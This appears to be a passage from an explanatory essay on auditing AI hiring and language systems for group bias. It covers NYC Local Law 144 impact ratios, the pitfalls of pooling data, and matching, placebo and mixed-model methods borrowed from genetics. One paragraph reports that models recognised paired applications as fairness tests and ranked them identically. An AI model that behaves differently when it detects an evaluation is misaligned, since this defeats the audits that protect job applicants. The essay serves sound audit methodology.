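New York City has had to write one of these measures into law. Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools to assess candidates for hiring or promotion unless the tools have had an independent bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bases the audit on selection rates. If 40 of 100 Hispanic women advance to an interview, their selection rate is 40%. The auditor then calculates

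$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

In one of DCWP's examples, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. For tools that give scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. They report results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. As a rule of thumb, US agencies regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city's law does not set a minimum or require employers to act on the results.

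The required calculation does not adjust for qualifications, so it cannot show whether a tool would treat two equally qualified applicants differently. The unadjusted ratio is still defensible as a measure of what happens to applicants, because it compares how often each group advances. Adjusting for qualifications could also hide a problem if the tool overvalues a credential that one group had less opportunity to obtain.

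Pooling data from several employers is harder to defend. The rule allows an audit to combine records from different employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position.

Pooling applicants across employers can produce the Berkeley problem. Suppose one employer selects 50% of its applicants and another selects 10%, and each selects men and women at the same rate. If 80% of the men but only 20% of the women apply to the first employer, and the rest apply to the second, the pooled selection rates are 42% for men and 18% for women. The impact ratio is 0.43, although neither employer's use of the tool disadvantages women.

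Pooling can also hide a disadvantage. Suppose the first employer selects 50% of men and 35% of women, and the second selects 20% of men and 14% of women. The impact ratio for women is 0.7 at both. If 80% of the women apply to the first employer and 80% of the men to the second, the pooled rates are 30.8% for women and 26% for men. Women appear to do better, and neither group's ratio is below 0.8. The pooled applicants don't match the applicants of either employer, so the pooled rates reflect a sampling mismatch and don't measure how either employer's applicants are served in actual use.

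Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. But the researchers could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Some employers' audits of tools from the vendor HireVue contained many identical results, possibly because their data were pooled. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) adds that the population figures in some audits suggest the data did not come from New York City.

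Published audits are also a selected sample. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found only 14 audit reports. The researchers suspected that employers were more likely to publish favourable results, since an unfavourable audit could invite a lawsuit. The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific position or are being considered for promotion. If a tool searches a database of résumés and invites fewer women to apply, the women it passes over do not appear in the audit.

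*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at a public employment agency in Barcelona, where staff used a commercial search tool to draw up shortlists. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but among jobs with mid-range salaries, women were shortlisted at only 0.79 times the rate of men. Here, dividing the data by salary revealed a gap rather than explaining one away. The dataset did not include candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience, so the audit cannot show whether the tool or the staff treated equally qualified women worse.

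New York's method of calculation appears unchanged. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still describes the original law, links to a rule and a list of common questions, and does not mention an amendment. In December 2025 the state comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, and the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects DCWP to become more aggressive. Stricter enforcement might lead employers to publish more audits, but the rule would still let them pool data from different employers and jobs.

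## Which genetic remedies work in an AI audit?

Once auditors have decided which group differences to adjust for, they can use a rough counterpart of each of the geneticists' main methods, but some are much less useful in auditing. Even in genetics, no method is best in every case. Bouaziz, Ambroise and Guedj (2011), in *Accounting for Population Stratification in Practice*, point out that performance depends on factors such as the type of population structure and the sample's balance and size.

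| Genetic method | Audit counterpart | What it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family designs | Paired prompts | Two versions that differ only in the signal of group membership | Best test of a reaction to that signal |
| Matching on ancestry | Matching on region, topic, task and provenance | Records of these factors, and overlap | Best default for real recordings, images and texts |
| Stratification score | Matching on a predicted probability | A good predictive model, and overlap | Useful when there are many factors |
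| Principal components | Adjusting for text embeddings | Embeddings that capture the confounder but not the group | Risky in dialect audits |
| Genomic control | Placebo comparisons | A comparison with no real group difference | A check, not a correction |
| Mixed models | Random effects for speakers, names and prompts | Many speakers or names | Necessary, but does not remove confounding |

### Paired prompts

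Family studies work because parents pass on their alleles at random. Auditors have even more control, since they can put any name on any application. The false gap of 0.32 points in Vohra and Ravikiran's side test arose because their schedule accidentally paired certain names with certain applications. When they reassigned the names so that every application got an equal number from each group, the gap fell to about 0.01.

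This prevents one group from getting weaker applications, but it cannot separate the race a name suggests from the name's other associations, such as social class. A geneticist wants to detect variants near an allele, but an auditor studying race does not want to measure class. Morla and colleagues say that isolating race would require a different experiment that holds perceived status constant.

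The auditor also writes both versions and can introduce differences by accident. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) used 60 names, and those that split into several tokens were mostly Asian, Black and Hispanic, so race and token length were related before the test began. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, avoided a similar problem in a test of a medical AI agent. Every patient description listed the same attributes in the same number of words, because in an earlier design the descriptions of patients with limited English had also differed in form.

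Artificial pairs can still be informative about real text. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used generated sentences to control topic and phrasing, and its bias measurements correlated strongly with those from real-world data. A strong correlation means the two methods rank biases similarly, but their estimates of the size of each bias may still differ.

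Models may also recognise a pair as a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names associated with different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. But they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show whether race affects the models' judgements. When asked what the request was for, the models described 89% of these comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, compared with only 2% of comparisons in which the applications also differed in quality and none of the applications they saw alone. Auditors should therefore show the versions separately or mix them with other applications.

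Paired prompts are the best way to find out whether a system reacts to a name, label or phrase. They cannot measure how well the system serves a group in actual use, which also depends on what members of the group say and do.

### Matching on source, topic and task

For real recordings, photographs or texts, auditors can limit comparisons to items that share the same region, topic, task and provenance. They have an advantage over geneticists, who must infer ancestry from DNA or family reports, because whoever collected the data usually knew where each item came from and could have recorded it. If nobody did, that information may be impossible to recover.

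Matching on several factors can leave too few items to compare. Four regions, ten topics, three tasks and two kinds of recording make 240 combinations. With 500 items per group, each combination would contain about two items from each group on average, and many would contain items from only one group. *Matching with Text Data* (2018) describes a trade-off between the quality of matches and their number. Auditors should therefore match on the few factors most likely to affect both the group mix and the error rate.

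Discarding unmatched items can also change what the result describes. In *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020) studied whether articles on international relations receive fewer citations when all the authors are women. The women's articles they could match were on average three years older than the full set of women's articles, and 8 percentage points more likely to have a tenured author. Their estimate of 6.5 fewer citations describes the matched articles, and the gap might be different for the others.

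Matching is still the best default for real data because it is easy to explain and a lack of overlap shows up immediately as a lack of matches.

### Matching on a single score

Auditors who have too many factors to match one by one can combine them into a score. The direct counterpart of the stratification score is the predicted probability of an error, given an item's source, topic and other characteristics. Auditors more often use the related propensity score, which in an audit is the probability that an item comes from a particular group. Koenecke and colleagues used propensity scores with speech snippets.

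Like the stratification score, an error score can be used for any comparison without fitting a new model, but it can hide a real gap between groups. Suppose a system's error rate is 10% on sport items and 20% on law items for group A, and 20% on sport items and 30% on law items for group B. If nearly all the sport items come from group B and nearly all the law items from group A, a model that ignores group will predict an error rate of about 20% for both topics. Matching on that prediction compares group B's sport items with group A's law items and finds no gap. Fitting the model only to group A's items would avoid this, if group A has enough sport items. Geneticists have less reason to worry about this problem, because a single allele usually has little effect on overall disease risk.

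Propensity scores can also pair very different texts. Roberts and colleagues warn that in a study of censorship on Chinese social media, a propensity score might match a post about a protest with a pornographic one because censors were equally likely to remove both. Such a match can be valid on average, but nobody can check it by reading the two posts.

Roberts and colleagues therefore match documents on their topics and on a score for how strongly their particular words predict the treatment, such as censorship. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, estimates how much of each document concerns each topic. The researchers keep only documents that have a counterpart similar in both topics and score.

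They tested the method on 3,201 real articles with an invented treatment and outcome. Both depended on whether the article used quantitative methods, which the matching procedure was not told. The true effect of the treatment was −0.2:

| Method | Average error of the estimate | 95% intervals containing the true effect | Articles kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.113 | 0% | 3,201 |
| Matching on the word score | −0.032 | 46% | 2,693 |
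| Matching on topics | −0.034 | 55% | 2,143 |
| Matching on both | −0.022 | 83% | 1,447 |

Matching on both removed about four-fifths of the bias but discarded more than half of the articles. Its 95% intervals were still too narrow and contained the true effect less than 95% of the time.

Roberts and colleagues recommend reading the matched pairs. A reader would notice if a topic model treated a parade and a protest as the same kind of event. Auditors can also read or listen to a sample of their own pairs, whereas a geneticist can't judge a match by looking at two genomes.

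### Text embeddings and the dialect under study

Auditors can adjust for a text's position in an embedding without discarding any items, much as geneticists adjust for principal components. This worked in Liu's test with male and female voices because the text contained no information about the voices.

In a dialect audit, the embedding comes from the same words that show the dialect, so dialect can affect a large part of it. In genetics, by contrast, one allele contributes very little to components computed from thousands of sites.

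Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested how much information language models retain about dialect. A simple classifier could use the internal states of nine models to tell African American English from standard English with at least 99% accuracy. Yet a separate embedding model gave tweets and their standard English translations an average similarity score of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated documents and 1 for identical texts. The two results come from different models, but they suggest that auditors should not take a high similarity score as proof that an embedding contains no information about dialect.

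If an embedding reveals the dialect, adjusting for the embedding destroys overlap, because all the texts at a given position are in the same dialect and there are none in another dialect to compare them with. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) describes the general problem that, given the full text, the probability that it has the feature under study is always 0 or 1. A regression will still produce an estimate, but the estimate relies on assumptions about texts that do not exist. Lacour and colleagues' Alzheimer's analysis had a milder version of this problem because one component was closely correlated with the variant they were testing.

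Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, measured the damage in simulations where certain words defined the treatment. The true effect was 0.5, and an unadjusted comparison overestimated it by 0.11. They then tried three ways of adjusting for a document's topics by weighting:

| Representation of the text | Average overestimate | Documents with an estimated treatment probability below 10% or above 90% |
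|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.090 | 99.98% |
| Words that define the treatment deleted first | 0.009 | 1.7% |
| All linear information about the treatment erased afterwards | 0.110 | Almost none |

Adjusting for the full text barely helped because the treated and untreated groups had almost no overlap. Erasing everything that predicted the treatment restored overlap but gave the same answer as no adjustment, because confounders predict the treatment by definition and so were erased too.

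Suppose the tweets in African American English are more often about sport. The auditor wants an embedding that captures the topic but not the dialect, and could try removing words such as "finna" before computing it. But much of the dialect is grammar. When a writer leaves out "is", there is no word to remove, and a marker in its place would reveal the dialect. Neubrander and colleagues' strongest guarantee applies only when researchers can delete every word that defines the treatment and ignore word order.

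*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) uses erasure for a different purpose. It removes information about a text's source or language from embeddings, so that, for example, a tweet and a bill summary that are both about immigration end up close together. This could help auditors find items on the same topic in different datasets. They would still have to match on the source, because the altered embedding no longer contains that information.

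Adjusting for text embeddings is useful when the group difference lies outside the text, as with voices or names. In speech audits, an embedding of the transcript leaves out pronunciation but can still contain dialect grammar. In written dialect audits, matching on topics that a person has checked is safer than adjusting for a full embedding.

### Placebo comparisons

The audit counterpart of genomic control is a placebo comparison, in which there should be no group difference.

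The simplest placebo is to shuffle the group labels at random. In the earlier example with 500 items per group, the error rates were 14% and 26% because the groups had different mixes of sources. After shuffling, the gap would average zero and would usually be less than 5 points in either direction. The real gap of 12 points is well outside that range, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But shuffling also removes the confounder, because it gives both groups the same mix of sources on average, so this placebo can't show how much of the 12 points came from the sources.

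The auditor could instead shuffle labels only among items from the same source, as Lacour and colleagues did within matched groups of people. The groups then keep their different mixes of sources, and the shuffled gaps average 12 points, the same as the real gap. This does reveal the confounding, but the auditor has to know each item's source and could simply have matched on it.

*CleanScore* (2026), a method for detecting whether a model has already seen a test's questions, includes a similar check. It compares a published question with new versions of it, then repeats the comparison with a randomly chosen version labelled as the original. Averaged over every possible choice of original, the difference is exactly zero. The check can expose mistakes in the code or scoring, but it does not show that the published question was as difficult as the new ones.

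Another placebo is to run an identical prompt twice. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a medical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases, and its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate ranged from 2.2% for intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. If an audit changed the patient's race and counted how often the decision changed, the count would include this random variation.

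Subtracting that rate does not isolate the effect of race, however. If a model chooses an action with probability $p_0$ for one group and $p_1$ for the other, the expected rate of different decisions on a case is

$$d = \frac{2p_0(1-p_0) + 2p_1(1-p_1)}{2} + (p_1-p_0)^2$$

The fraction is the average rate at which repeated runs of the model give different results. If the model takes an action 50% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second, two runs for the first group will differ 50% of the time, and so will one run from each group. Auditors would find no excess difference between the groups, although the action is 10 percentage points more common for the second. They should therefore also report which group received the action more often.

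Names from the same group make a more demanding placebo. Vohra and Ravikiran split such names into invented groups to see how often their ranking test would find a false difference. *Variation and Instability in Dialect-Based Embedding Spaces* (2023) applies the same idea to regional English by comparing the variation between regions with the variation within each one. These placebos measure ordinary variation, but they cannot detect whether the Black and white names in an audit differ in social class.

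To replicate genomic control fully, an AI audit would need many labels that differ in source as much as the real groups do but have no effect on the system. Such labels are hard to find, and poorly chosen ones can mislead auditors. In genetics, the choice of markers can make genomic control too strict or too lenient, according to *A method to correct for population structure using a segregation model*. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) notes that a placebo related to the real treatment can pick up some of its effect. For instance, if auditors used neighbourhood as a placebo for race, they could mistake a real racial difference for an artefact.

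Planting a known gap also helps to show whether the audit can detect one. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking tests, a planted gap of 0.50 came out as 0.48. A planted gap of 0.10 came out as 0.08, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so the test could easily have missed a real gap of that size.

### Random effects for speakers, names and prompts

In genetics, a mixed model can account for both close relatives and some differences in ancestry. The usual audit model records only which items share a speaker, name or prompt, so it treats different speakers as unrelated even if they come from the same city. Auditors should use random effects for speakers, names or prompts that recur, but they also need to match on city or include it in the model.

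These models also need enough names or speakers per group. In one analysis, Vohra and Ravikiran's mixed model attributed much of the variation to individual names. Because each name belonged to only one race, the model could not easily separate the effect of race from the effects of individual names, and its confidence interval was five times as wide as the one from a sample a quarter of the size. They replaced the model with a simpler one.

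### Too few markers and no overlap

Geneticists can reconstruct unrecorded ancestry from many unrelated sites in the genome, but an AI audit has no equivalent data. It may have only a speaker's age, gender and city. An embedding provides more numbers, but they describe the same input that the system is responding to. Auditors therefore depend much more on what the data collectors recorded.

A lack of overlap is worse, because analysis alone cannot fix it. If each group's recordings come from a different city, a regression cannot separate the effect of group from the effect of city without an outside assumption, and more recordings collected the same way would not help. Mitchell and colleagues got around this problem by genotyping some controls again alongside the cases. Auditors could record some speakers with both cities' equipment, or recruit members of both groups in each city.

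### Why the reference mix matters

Even with good overlap, there may be more than one matched gap. Suppose a system gets 10% of items from source X wrong for both groups. On source Y, it gets 30% wrong for group A and 34% for group B. Source X supplies 80% of group A's items and 20% of group B's. Auditors can compare the groups as they are or give both the same mix of sources:

| Mix of sources | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Gap |
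|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own mix | 14.0% | 29.2% | 15.2 points |
| Group A's mix for both (80% X, 20% Y) | 14.0% | 14.8% | 0.8 points |
| Equal shares for both (50% X, 50% Y) | 20.0% | 22.0% | 2.0 points |
| Group B's mix for both (20% X, 80% Y) | 26.0% | 29.2% | 3.2 points |

The system treats the groups differently only on source Y, where the gap is 4 points. The matched gap is therefore 4 points multiplied by the share of items from Y in the chosen mix. An auditor who wanted the system to look fair could choose a mix with 20% of items from Y and report a gap of 0.8 points, while a critic could choose 80% and report 3.2. Readers can't interpret either number very well unless they know the mix.

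The gap on source Y is also the hardest part to measure. With 500 items per group, only 100 of group A's items come from Y, and the 4-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points. The raw gap of 15.2 points would be highly significant, but auditors could not tell whether the system treats the groups differently.

Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting the results with each group as the reference. They compared deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of intensive care data. Changing the reference reversed the sign of at least one part of the decomposition in 27 subsets with linear regression, and in 76 with a pretrained neural network, which is a more flexible model. Many of these reversals were not statistically significant, but they show that using a more flexible model does not remove the need to choose a reference.

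### An audit procedure

1. **State the question.** Decide whether the audit should measure a reaction to group membership, a gap in actual use or the cause of a gap. Choose the factors to adjust for and the reference mix before looking at the results.
2. **Record the source of every item.** Include its region, dialect, topic, task and provenance, and note which items share a speaker, name or prompt.
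3. **Check for overlap.** Count each group's items in every stratum. If a stratum contains only one group, collect more data or leave it out of the matched comparison and say so.
4. **Make the comparison.** Use paired prompts to test a reaction to a name or phrase, and match real items for other questions. Read or listen to a sample of the pairs to look for unintended differences.
5. **Test the audit itself.** Repeat identical inputs, compare names or speakers from the same group, and plant a gap of known size.
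6. **Calculate the uncertainty.** Allow for repeated speakers, names and prompts, and give the number of each as well as the number of items.
7. **Report the raw and matched gaps together.** Pfohl and colleagues also recommend using controlled comparisons alongside ordinary disaggregated results. In the example above, the report would give the raw gap of 15.2 points, the gaps of 0 on source X and 4 on source Y, and the matched gaps of 0.8 with group A's mix and 3.2 with group B's, each with a confidence interval.
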